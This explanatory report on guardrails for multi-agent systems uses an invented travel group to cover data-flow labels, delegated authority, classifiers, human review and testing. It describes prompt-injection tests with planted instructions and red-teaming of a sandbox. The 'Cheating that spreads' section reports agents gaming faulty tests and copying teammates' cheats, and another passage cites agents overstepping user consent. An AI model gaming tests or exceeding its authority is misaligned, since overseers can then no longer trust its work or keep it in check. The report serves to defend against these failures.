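The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line labels any tool result that contains passport data. The second passes the label to every event that depends on a labelled one, however long the chain. The last line blocks an email to an outside address if the label has reached it. The engine would apply the rule as follows:

1. `look_up_booking` returns Anna's record. The database marks the passport field, so the engine labels this event.
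2. The refund agent's model reads the record and writes the summary. The summary depends on the record and inherits the label.
3. The assistant reads the summary and calls `send_email`. The call depends on the summary, so it inherits the label too.
4. The insurer's address is outside the group, and the engine denies the call.

FORGE builds the record of dependencies, called an event graph, across all the agents involved. Checking only the assistant would fail here because the assistant never opened the booking record.

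The rule would also block the email if the summary said only "€240 refunded on 3 June". FORGE assumes that a model's message depends on everything the model has read, since nobody can tell from outside which parts it used. The refund agent doesn't need passport numbers, so the group can avoid the block by having the gateway's response interceptor remove them before the label is applied. For data that the agent does need, ordinary code could write the proof of refund from the amount and the date instead of using the model's summary.

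The drawbacks of such rules depend on how broadly they apply. Palumbo and colleagues ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a test in which tool results contain planted instructions. Every configuration in the table also repeated the user's request after each set of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
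| A model chooses the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, with rules on the origin of each action and argument | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, with a strict rule from an earlier system | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The strict rule forbids any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted content. It stopped barely more attacks than the finer rules, and the agent completed about half as many tasks under it. Even the finer rules lowered task completion by 21 percentage points compared with no added defence. That loss may be justified for passport data, but hardly for an email about luggage allowances.

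FORGE did better in customer service, where it raised average success across three newer models from 74.7% to 81.5% on an airline's tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on a shop's tasks. Many of the rules there concerned refunds, consent and eligibility, so the gains do not show how much data tracking contributed. FORGE also has no built-in way to handle time, so the group's developers would have to handle timestamps themselves to enforce a limit such as "two refunds in 24 hours".

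### Labels that stay with stored data

Data can also leave a conversation and come back later. If the refund agent saves its summary as a note on the booking, another agent may read the note a week afterwards. The passport rule then works only if the label stays with the note.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for coding agents, which run commands on a computer and can copy a file under any name. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because copying the inventory over the report also gave the report the inventory's label.

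A command's text often doesn't reveal what the command will do, so Tether first runs it on a disposable layer of the file system. Tether monitors which files the command reads and writes, and holds back its network requests. The policy engine then checks the observed actions. If all of them comply, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

The policies are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, proved seven properties of their test policy for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled secret never reaches an outside host. The proofs assume that Tether has observed the actions correctly. The researchers also used another model to attack the system. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against the first version, partly because Tether failed to detect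 one way of linking files, and in none after two rounds of repairs.

On recorded runs from two collections of programming and administration tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could model, but also 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's auto mode, which relies on a model's judgment, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave auto mode their policy in writing, it caught slightly fewer attacks but wrongly blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs, a lower rate than Tether's.

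The perfect score has a narrow scope. Only someone who understands the content can judge between 22% and 28% of the recorded runs, depending on the collection, such as those with a harmful change to a program that the agent was allowed to edit. Tether also can't yet trace databases or background processes, although it can block them. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. The invented refund agent works with a few fixed tools and doesn't need a disposable file system, but the group could borrow the idea of storing a label with every note an agent saves.

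### Whose authority a sub-agent carries

The refund agent has a powerful permission, and it acts on somebody else's request when the customer assistant delegates to it. If it used its full permission for every request, anyone who could persuade the assistant could reach any booking. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

The refund agent should therefore act with Anna's authority, limited to the task. The simplest way to do this is for the group's software to sign a grant after Anna logs in. The assistant passes the grant on but cannot use it, because it has no permission to call `issue_refund`. The refund agent has that permission but can use it only within the grant.

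Each further delegation may remove permissions from the grant but never add any. Otherwise an agent could escape its limits by asking a helper with wider permissions to act for it. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe the general problem as individually valid permissions that combine into an unauthorised chain of actions. For example, an agent that may read bookings and an agent that may send emails can together disclose an itinerary, even if neither could alone.

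Tether's policy language has a construct that fits this requirement. If one policy "requires" another, both must allow an action, and the researchers proved that no later rule can override a denial by the required policy. In the hypothetical group, the payee check could be a required policy for every agent that handles refunds, including agents added later.

Approvals should not pass down automatically either. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system in which several agents study the side effects of medicines. One of them needs a supervisor's approval to query a US government database of drug labels. Each delegation counted as a new session and needed a new approval. FORGE reduced the number of unapproved queries in 15 runs from 40 to zero, and all 15 answers were still correct. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, because the agents usually tried the query first, were refused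 and then asked for approval.

For Anna's €240 refund, the grant could be the ten-minute, single-booking credential described earlier. It would also include her customer number, the brand that sold the trip, the brand of the website she is using, the legal rules that apply, and the version of the table those rules came from.

The enforcement point in front of `issue_refund` can look up the brand again, but some agents never handle a booking, so the brand and the jurisdiction have to be passed along with the task. If the group added an agent that only writes emails and gave it just a text and an address, its enforcement point could not apply the rule that the budget brand allows only fixed texts, or the rule that Anna's data may not go to a model in a country the group hasn't approved for her.

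Restrictions must also pass from a sub-agent back to the agent that delegated the task. After the refund agent has read a passport number, the assistant that receives its answer must inherit the sensitivity label. Kaptein and colleagues would pass back at least the highest sensitivity of the data and any barriers between departments that now apply. They consider it unsettled whether a sub-agent's violation should also count against the delegating agent. In the invented group, refunds should be totalled per booking rather than per agent, or five sub-agents could each refund up to €400 on the same booking.

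### Fair decisions with an unfair total

Some violations appear only in statistics across many decisions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues show in their paper on ARIA, the governance architecture for banks, that agents can pass every local check while the bank as a whole treats one group of people worse than others.

The argument uses two groups of equally creditworthy loan applicants. One group has short credit histories, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Each agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its estimate to get a final score, then approves applicants who score above a cut-off. The local check requires each agent to treat two people with the same final score in the same way.

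Suppose two applicants both have an estimate of 0.60, the cut-off is 0.50 and the agent subtracts 0.3 times the uncertainty from the estimate. The first applicant has an uncertainty of 0.30, scores 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51 and gets the loan. The second has an uncertainty of 0.65, scores 0.60 − 0.195 = 0.405 and is refused. The agent has followed the rule in both cases, but over thousands of applications it approves fewer people with short histories.

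In a simulation with 200 such agents, the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points with no violations of the local check. When software monitored the gap and reduced the authority of the most cautious agents, the gap stayed at 5.2 points.

The agents in the simulation were simple formulas, and the researchers made them steadily more cautious, so the gap was bound to grow. The monitoring software could also measure the gap perfectly. The argument doesn't really depend on having many agents, because one agent with the same formula would produce the same kind of gap. The local check didn't compare outcomes between groups. Even so, a company that tests only individual decisions will not find such a gap.

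The invented travel group could have a similar problem. Bookings imported from the small tour operator have incomplete records, so the refund agent sends more of them to a person, and those customers wait longer. If most of those customers are elderly, the group is treating older customers worse, even though each decision was reasonable. The group could compare waiting times and refusals by age and sales channel each month, within the limits of data protection law.

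de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also propose comparing the overall mix of decisions with the mix the company expects. In a second simulation, this gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation became visible, against 12 steps for a monitor that counted forbidden actions. They had designed the drift to begin among harmless actions, which favours the earlier warning. A real fault might appear without any such prelude.

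### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to write code just to satisfy a test. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

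When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier submissions and see whether software had accepted or rejected them. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected code still cheated. Seeing the code may be enough to lead agents to cheat, because it shows a method that works. A warning from an honest teammate was more effective, provided it came before the system had accepted the cheat. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% when it was marked as accepted.

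Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random after the first one, so part of this difference may have other causes. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Most of the agents used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and behavior differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat, so nobody knows how often this would happen among refund agents.

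The risk is still plausible wherever agents share a record of past cases. Suppose one of the invented group's refund agents finds that writing "airline confirmed by phone" in the reason field gets a doubtful refund approved. Other agents that consult the case as an example may do the same. This trick could work on a check that accepts the agent's own explanation, but not on the Cedar rule, which reads the cancellation from the booking system. The group should keep bad cases out of the shared record instead of marking them as rejected, although Vaid has not tested whether removal stops the spread. It should also investigate any sudden rise in refunds with the same unusual reason.

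### State, delay and false alarms

Rules that depend on earlier steps are harder to run than the single-call checks described earlier. If the group loses its refund totals in a crash, the engine can't distinguish a first refund from a second, and payments have to wait until somebody restores the totals from the payment provider's records. The history is also sensitive, since a log used to prove where a passport number went may contain the number itself. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping decisions and labels in one log and the contents of each step in a second log with stricter access.

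The delay depends mostly on the method. FORGE usually decided in less than a millisecond, even with 32 agents running at once, and lengthened customer-service tasks by less than 7%. With a mid-sized open model, Agent-C increased the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds, a difference of about two and a half minutes that a customer would notice. An ordinary database query would be enough to check the invented group's rule on totals.

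False alarms are likely to be a bigger burden than either. Suppose one of the 600 refund requests on a busy day is part of a real violation, and a sequence rule wrongly flags 4.7% of the rest, the rate that Sistla and colleagues measured for coding agents. Staff would receive 28 false alarms along with the real one. Reviewing all 29 at four minutes each would take just under two hours. The group has time for that, but the greater danger is that staff will approve flagged requests without properly checking them.

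The rule on refund totals should cause few such alarms, because it depends on exact amounts. The passport rule could cause many, since a label spreads to everything a model writes after reading the data. The group should therefore label only the fields that would do real harm if they leaked outside the company.

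## Rules that need judgment: classifiers and human approval

A model or a person has to interpret some rules, such as "keep to the brand's tone" or a ban on promising compensation. Suppose the invented budget brand forbids such promises, but its assistant writes to a stranded customer, "We'll make sure you get something for the wait." This breaks the rule, but it involves no tool call, amount or sensitive data, so the checks on payments, sequences and data flows would miss it. A search for the word "compensation" would also miss it, and would wrongly flag the reply "I'm afraid we can't offer compensation".

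### Fixed categories and written policies

Older classifiers are trained on thousands of texts that people have labeled safe or unsafe, until their answers match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy behind the labels and has to infer it. These classifiers run quickly and take little compute. But if the budget brand decided to allow vouchers, somebody would have to relabel the examples and train the classifier again.

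A policy-reading classifier is a language model that receives the written rules along with the text it classifies every time it runs, so an edit to the rules takes effect with the next decision.

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, developed an early classifier of this kind, citing the Air Canada case as a reason. They tested classifiers on 543 conversations governed by company rules on matters such as discounts, returns and tone. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. Llama Guard 3 scored 13 out of 100 and three other guard models scored between 21 and 38, even though the researchers had added the custom rules to the models' prompts where the format allowed it. DynaGuard's largest version scored 73, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini.

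DynaGuard had an advantage because its training data came from the same project as the test. Its explanations may be as useful as its verdicts. When the researchers gave them to a small chat model that had broken an instruction, the model's accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. The invented assistant could use such explanations to rewrite a reply before the customer sees it.

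### gpt-oss-safeguard step by step

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Anyone can download it, so a company can check its customers' conversations on its own servers. The model takes two inputs, a policy and the content to classify.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples close to the borderline. Early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) works best, though the model can cope with about 10,000. The guide advises against words like "generally" and recommends a way to send ambiguous cases to a person. The invented budget brand's policy could begin like this:

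```
INSTRUCTIONS
Decide whether the draft reply breaks this policy.
Return 1 (breaks it), 0 (does not) or E (a person should decide),
with the number of the rule and a one-sentence reason.
```

DEFINITIONS
Compensation: money, vouchers or upgrades beyond the refund owed.

BREAKS THE POLICY (1)
C1  The reply says or implies that compensation will come.

Explaining how to make a complaint (C2) does not break the rule (0), nor does confirming a refund that the booking system shows as owed (C3).

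EXAMPLES
"We'll make sure you get something for the wait."      1, C1
"Our complaints team can look at your case."           0, C2
```

The harness sends this policy and the assistant's draft to the model, which reasons about how the rules apply. The developer sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Here the reasoning might be that "something for the wait" could mean the refund already owed, but that the customer would expect more. The model returns `1, C1` and a reason. The company's software determines what happens next. For example, the harness could hold the reply, pass the reason to the assistant and request another draft.

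A developer can read the reasoning to find out why the model flagged a harmless reply, then reword the policy. But IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the model did, so it can help with debugging but doesn't prove the cause.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. It therefore runs small, fast classifiers before its own internal version to find content that might be relevant, and sometimes lets the slower check finish after the user has received the answer. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. According to the user guide, putting several policies in one prompt lowers accuracy slightly.

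### Longer and harder policies

That loss can be much larger when the rules interact, as the COPAL test of chatbots also found. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave classifiers 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of rising difficulty. The simplest policies contain independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only if the user mentions a deadline. The hardest level keeps the exceptions and conditions but uses fictional concepts, so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge of safety. The classifier has to name every rule that the conversation breaks, usually about six, and no others.

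| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| In fictional concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Each percentage is the share of conversations for which the model's list was exactly right. This is a stricter test than most companies need, because a single correct flag is enough to hold a reply. Other models produced the answer key by majority vote, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the key.

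The last column is the most useful for designing a guardrail. On cases with exceptions and conditions, the 120-billion-parameter model's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already arranged. That takes 29 runs of the model instead of one. The invented group can reduce the number of runs by keeping everything that code can decide out of the classifier's policy, which might leave four or five judged rules per brand. DynaGuard did poorly even with one rule at a time, getting 6.5% of the simplest cases exactly right, so its good result on its own test did not carry over to this one.

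Zhang and colleagues traced many errors to models matching words without checking who said them or whether the speaker denied them. A classifier that makes this mistake would flag the invented assistant for writing, "You mentioned that another airline promised you compensation." *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) reports a similar weakness. Cisneros-Velarde wrote 225 requests to test nine company policies, and many of the permitted requests shared words with the policy. For example, one policy banned access to temporary session files, and one permitted request was to store some working files temporarily. The best combination of model and method was right only 55% of the time, and it flagged nearly half of the permitted requests.

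Newer work tries to reduce how often models reason. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at the bank Capital One to judge a user's request against a list of policies. For each policy, the model first predicts whether the decision is hard, and reasons only if it is. During training, the researchers compared its verdicts with and without reasoning. The model received the highest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the heaviest penalty when reasoning made a correct verdict wrong.

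| Model | F1 on policies not used in training | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, never reasons | 86.6 | 2.6 s |
| AdaGuard, reasons on hard policies | 88.2 | 7.5 s |
| AdaGuard, always reasons | 88.2 | 11.6 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 8.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 63.0 s |
| DynaGuard-8b, with reasoning | 79.4 | 6.7 s |
| Gemma-4-26b, no guard training | 88.8 | 3.9 s |

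Selective reasoning performed as well as constant reasoning and took about two thirds as long, but it was only 1.6 points better than no reasoning. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used on and changed about 17% from right to wrong. Gemma, an ordinary open model from Google, was slightly more accurate than AdaGuard and faster, though it is several times larger and needs more memory.

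These scores probably overstate how well the models would handle a brand's rules. Kazemi Rad and colleagues generated the test policies from public safety datasets, using the same software that produced the training data. Llama Guard 3 scored 74 on this test but only 13 on DynaGuard's company rules, which suggests that most of the test policies resemble ordinary safety categories. AdaGuard also judges only what users write, so its results don't cover promises made by an assistant.

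### Judging actions

All the results above concern text. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a judge on actions, in a system called JevAct that checks an agent's tool calls before they change a record. A language model first translates the company's policy into code and yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes a change, the check has three steps:

1. Code looks for violations that the records can prove, such as a booking that is too old to cancel.
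2. A separate model, Kev-27B, answers questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation or only asked about one. It returns a probability for each answer without writing any text, and an answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.
3. A logical rule combines the answers. If the call fails, the agent receives the reasons and can try again.

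On the simulated airline that Reddy and colleagues also used, GPT-4.1 completed 50% of tasks without the check and 72% with it. It completed 68% with code alone and 57% with the judge alone, so most of the gain came from rules that needed no judgment. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 tasks. With the check, the share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose for four of six agents and fell for the other two.

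Some of the benefit may come from giving the agent a chance to reconsider. Flagging every change once, without checking it, helped gpt-oss-120b as much as the full check did, but it didn't help GPT-4.1. In a sample of 260 labelled calls, 42 of the 101 wrong ones passed every question, because the questions covered the company's policy and not what the customer wanted. The check could miss a refund on the wrong one of a customer's two bookings, for example.

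JevAct also stops checking after two rejections and carries out the agent's next proposal. This keeps a faulty check from blocking the agent indefinitely, but it would be unsuitable for payments.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier that judges actions in real use. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking, and a second stage reasons about what the first flags. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. The tradeoff was that the two stages together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

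In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, but that request did not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the shared history. In the invented group, a customer who writes "yes, please sort it out" may not have agreed to a voucher instead of money. This is another reason for the website to record the customer's click.

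### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the invented group has 100,000 conversations a month, and 0.5% of them contain a forbidden promise. The classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations.

- There are 500 violations, of which the classifier catches 475 and misses 25.
- There are 99,500 harmless conversations, of which it flags 1,990.
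- It raises 2,465 flags in total, and 475 of them, about 19%, are correct.

In general, if r is the share of conversations with a violation, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of correct flags is:

r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The false-alarm rate matters so much because it applies to nearly all the traffic. If violations were ten times rarer, only about 2% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

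A second stage can help. The next table uses the rates from Anthropic's two-stage classifier (83% detection and 0.4% false alarms), which come from coding and might not hold for customer service.

| | One check | Fast check, then a careful one |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 500 | 475 | 415 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 1,990 | 398 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 19% | 51% |
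| Review time at four minutes per flag | 164 hours | 54 hours |

The careful check saves 110 hours of work and lets 60 more violations through. Whether that is a good trade depends on the rule.

### Thresholds for tone and for payments

Many classifiers return a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which its software acts. A low threshold catches more violations and raises more false alarms. One way to choose it is to compare the cost of a review with the loss that the review could prevent. If p is the probability of a violation, a review pays for itself when:

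p × loss > cost of review

Suppose a four-minute review costs the invented group €2. Wrongly granting a €200 goodwill refund costs it €200, so a review is worthwhile if the probability of a mistake is above 1%. For a €40 refund, the threshold rises to 5%. If a reply in the wrong tone costs the brand perhaps €2.50 in goodwill, a review is worthwhile only above 80%. These calculations assume that the reviewer always notices the mistake, so the real thresholds should be somewhat higher.

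What happens after a flag should differ too. Software should hold a doubtful payment until a person approves or rejects it. If a reply is flagged for tone, the software can ask the assistant for one new draft and then send it, because a customer waiting for an answer would rather have a clumsy one than none. Staff can read a sample of replies each week to check whether the tone is drifting.

"Do not promise compensation" is a rule about text, but a broken promise can cost as much as a wrong payment, as it did for Air Canada. The classifier should therefore have a low threshold for flagging replies. Reviewing every flagged reply by hand would be expensive, so the assistant should rewrite them first, and a person should review only those that are flagged again.

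The arithmetic works only if the scores behave like probabilities, so that about one in 20 cases with a score of 0.05 is a violation. *Think Before You Act* cautions that its judge's probabilities may not meet this standard. The group can check by having people label a few hundred cases at different scores, and it has to repeat the check for each brand and language.

### A score inside a gateway rule

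A hard rule can also use a classifier's score. In AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a rule can combine this score with the facts of a tool call and the session's history. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, tried this with a rule against violent language. The gateway sends the user's message to the classifier, receives a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the request if the score exceeds the default threshold of 0.2. The threshold can be changed, and one of AWS's examples sets it at 0.7 for violence.

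AWS's built-in classifiers cover harmful content, attacks on the prompt and sensitive information, so none of them could judge whether a customer deserves a goodwill refund. The invented group would have to run its own classifier before the policy check and add the result to the call. In the form of the earlier Cedar example, the luxury brand's rule could read:

```
// L1: goodwill refunds by the luxury brand
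permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Booking
)
when {
  resource.brand == "luxury" &&
  context.cents > 0 &&
  context.cents <= 20000 &&
  context.goodwillRisk <= 1
};
```

`goodwillRisk` is the classifier's estimate of the probability, in whole per cent, that the case does not justify a refund. The payee check still applies as a separate ban. The permission requires a score, so a missing score leads to a denial.

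The comparison with 1 always gives the same answer for the same score, but the score can vary. When Jinno sent the same Japanese threat four times to one model behind the gateway, the rule blocked it three times. He suspects that the score fluctuated around the threshold. AWS describes its enforcement as deterministic, which is true of the rule but not of the classifier. If the classifier underestimates the risk in 5% of the cases that don't deserve a refund, the gateway will let those through. The €200 cap and the payee check apply whatever the score is, which limits the damage.

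Jinno also found that the gateway's check on outgoing text could not handle replies that arrive word by word, and blocked all of them. To check a reply before the customer reads it, a company has to wait for the complete text, which delays the reply.

### Which actions need a person

When neither code nor a classifier is reliable enough, a person can decide, but people have limited time and attention. IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint, which the invented group could apply as follows.

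| IMDA's checkpoint | Approval in the invented group |
|---|---|
| High-stakes actions | Refunds above the automatic limit, and refusals of money that a customer claims to be owed |
| Irreversible actions | Emails with free text or to an address that is not on the booking |
| Unusual behaviour | A refund agent that suddenly requests five times as many refunds as usual |
| Limits set by the user | A business customer's request to approve every change above €1,000 |

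IMDA gives payments and messages as examples of irreversible actions. Taken literally, these examples would include all 600 refunds on the busy day described earlier and every routine confirmation email, so the group has to combine this checkpoint with its existing risk ranking.

IMDA says approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. One of its case studies describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which explains complicated commands in plain language before the user approves them. For a database backup, it explains that the command will not change the original data.

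Such explanations have a weakness if the agent writes them itself, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will explain it wrongly. A persuasive explanation can also lead to a bad decision, which is why Anthropic keeps the agent's messages from its classifier. For a €180 goodwill refund, the invented group's reviewer should therefore see:

- the payee, the amount and the brand, taken from the booking system
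- the customer's request in the customer's own words
- the reason the software held the payment, such as a high risk score
- the agent's argument for the refund, labelled as the agent's
- any legal deadline
- buttons to approve, change the amount or refuse.

IMDA suggests asking for a written justification before high-risk decisions. The group could require a one-sentence justification for refunds above €1,000, which would be hard to write without reading the case.

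### How well people review

The best current evidence on human approval comes from coding, and it suggests that people rarely reject dangerous commands. In a 2026 experiment reported by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected an agent's commands. The researchers replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

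Human approval would have added little to the classifier. People stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%).

Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not harm their own projects. Employees who handle the company's money may pay more attention. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands each side blocked. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

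Data from ordinary use suggest that people review some things more critically than others. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Some of the rejections may reflect taste rather than vigilance. Still, plans arrive less often than commands and give users something to judge, which is a reason to ask for approval less often and for more important decisions.

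Approval fatigue is the loss of attention after many requests, so fewer requests should reduce it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion, and it can affect even the first request of the day. The low rate early in the sessions suggests that fatigue was not the only problem. IMDA recommends training reviewers to recognise typical failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy. It also recommends showing a confidence score, but a high score might make automation bias worse, so the group could test its request screen with and without the score.

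### The reviewers' workload

The invented group can now estimate how many reviewers it needs. If every day were as busy as the one described earlier, it would have 30 refunds a day above €500, or 900 a month, which take 60 hours to review. The single classifier for forbidden promises adds 164 hours of review, for a total of 224. A reviewer who works seven hours a day for 21 days has 147 hours, so the group needs about one and a half reviewers. With the two-stage classifier, the total falls to 114 hours, which one reviewer can cover.

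Reviewing requests takes hours, and reviewers can also miss violations. The single classifier and the large refunds produce about 112 requests a day, and the two-stage version produces about 57. If reviewers noticed only 13.6% of violations, as the testers did, they would notice only about 65 of the 475 promises that the single classifier caught. Real reviewers would probably do better when one flag in five is justified, and better still when one in two is. But a company that assumes its staff will notice every violation its classifier catches will overestimate its protection.

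Besides rejection rates, IMDA advises companies to monitor how long reviewers take and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from the others'. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret by itself, because if only one large refund in 300 is wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.7% of them. Response times are more informative, because nobody can compare a booking, a payee and a customer's message in three seconds. The group could also add a few fake refunds with known mistakes to the queue each month, with payment disabled, and count how many the reviewers catch.

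IMDA recommends denying an action by default if reviewers can't be reached. The same applies if an agent attempts an action that no approval rule covers. If the law requires a refund, the denial should only postpone the payment.

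## Testing the rules and keeping them current

The invented travel group now uses code to check some rules, a classifier to judge others, and a person to decide some cases. Each of these methods can work for one brand or country and fail for another. Suppose the group's agents serve six use cases for two brands in three jurisdictions, which makes 36 combinations. Testing 40 rules in every combination would take 1,440 tests, and trying ten wordings of each customer's request would raise that to 14,400.

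### Choosing what to test

The group can test its hard rules in every cell by sending prepared tool calls straight to the policy engine, where even 1,440 calls take only seconds. Tests of the whole system are slower, because a model has to read a message, find a booking and choose its tool calls. Somebody also has to decide the correct outcome beforehand, which would take 240 hours at ten minutes per cell.

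Testers of other kinds of software rarely try every combination either. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), most software failures involve only one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. Testing every pair of values at least once is therefore a good start, and the invented group can do this with 18 of its 36 combinations.

| Use case | Germany | Singapore | California |
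|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before a sale | Luxury | Budget | Luxury |
| Refunds for cancelled trips | Budget | Luxury | Budget |
| Goodwill requests | Luxury | Budget | Luxury |
| Complaints | Budget | Luxury | Budget |
| Questions about a booking | Luxury | Budget | Luxury |
| Service staff's own requests | Budget | Luxury | Budget |

Every use case appears with both brands and all three jurisdictions, and every jurisdiction appears with both brands. If the 40 rules count as a fourth factor, 240 of the 1,440 cells are enough to cover every pair of values.

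NIST warns that testing pairs of factors is not enough, although it has not seen a failure that involved more than six factors. For example, if the approval queue left out the legal deadline only for the luxury brand's German refunds, testing the 18 combinations would not reveal the error, because they include German refunds only for the budget brand.

The group should therefore also choose by risk. It could test the five rules whose failure would do the most harm, such as the payee check, in all 36 combinations, and the other 35 rules in six combinations each. That makes 390 cells, which would take 65 hours to prepare. Amounts are also a factor, and the most useful ones to test are each limit and one cent above it.

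In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal assistant at City Developments, a Singaporean property company. Knovel covered every combination of seven user accounts and four business areas, and compared the answers that restricted accounts received with those for authorised accounts. The invented group could test `look_up_booking` in the same way.

Running the tests is fairly cheap. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test of agents that handle customer records, running 555 tasks cost about $16 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $191 with Claude Opus 5. At those rates, running ten wordings of each of the 390 cells five times would cost the group about $570 to $6,700, not counting the cost of the models that play the customer and judge the replies.

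### Five measures

The table shows how the group could calculate the main results, with invented figures.

| Measure | Calculation | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Violations allowed | Forbidden actions that ran, out of all that agents attempted | 2 of 400 (0.5%) |
| Proper actions blocked | Permitted actions that a check refused, out of all that agents attempted | 18 of 600 (3%) |
| Tasks completed | Runs with the correct final records and no violation, out of all runs | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |
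| Delay | Extra time per request, for a typical request and for the slowest 5% | 0.4 and 3 seconds |
| Share of actions checked | Payments with a matching decision, out of all payments at the provider | 597 of 600 (99.5%) |

An unchecked payment leaves no record of a decision, so the last measure requires the payment provider's own records. In this example, three payments took a route that bypassed the check. Until somebody finds that route, the group can't rely on the other four figures.

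A low violation rate means little on its own, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions. Banerjee and colleagues tested sixteen systems on tasks with explicit prohibitions. The systems obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, a leaderboard for agents that automate office work, lists 0.00 violations per task for some small, older models such as Gemma 3 27B, probably because they attempted very little.

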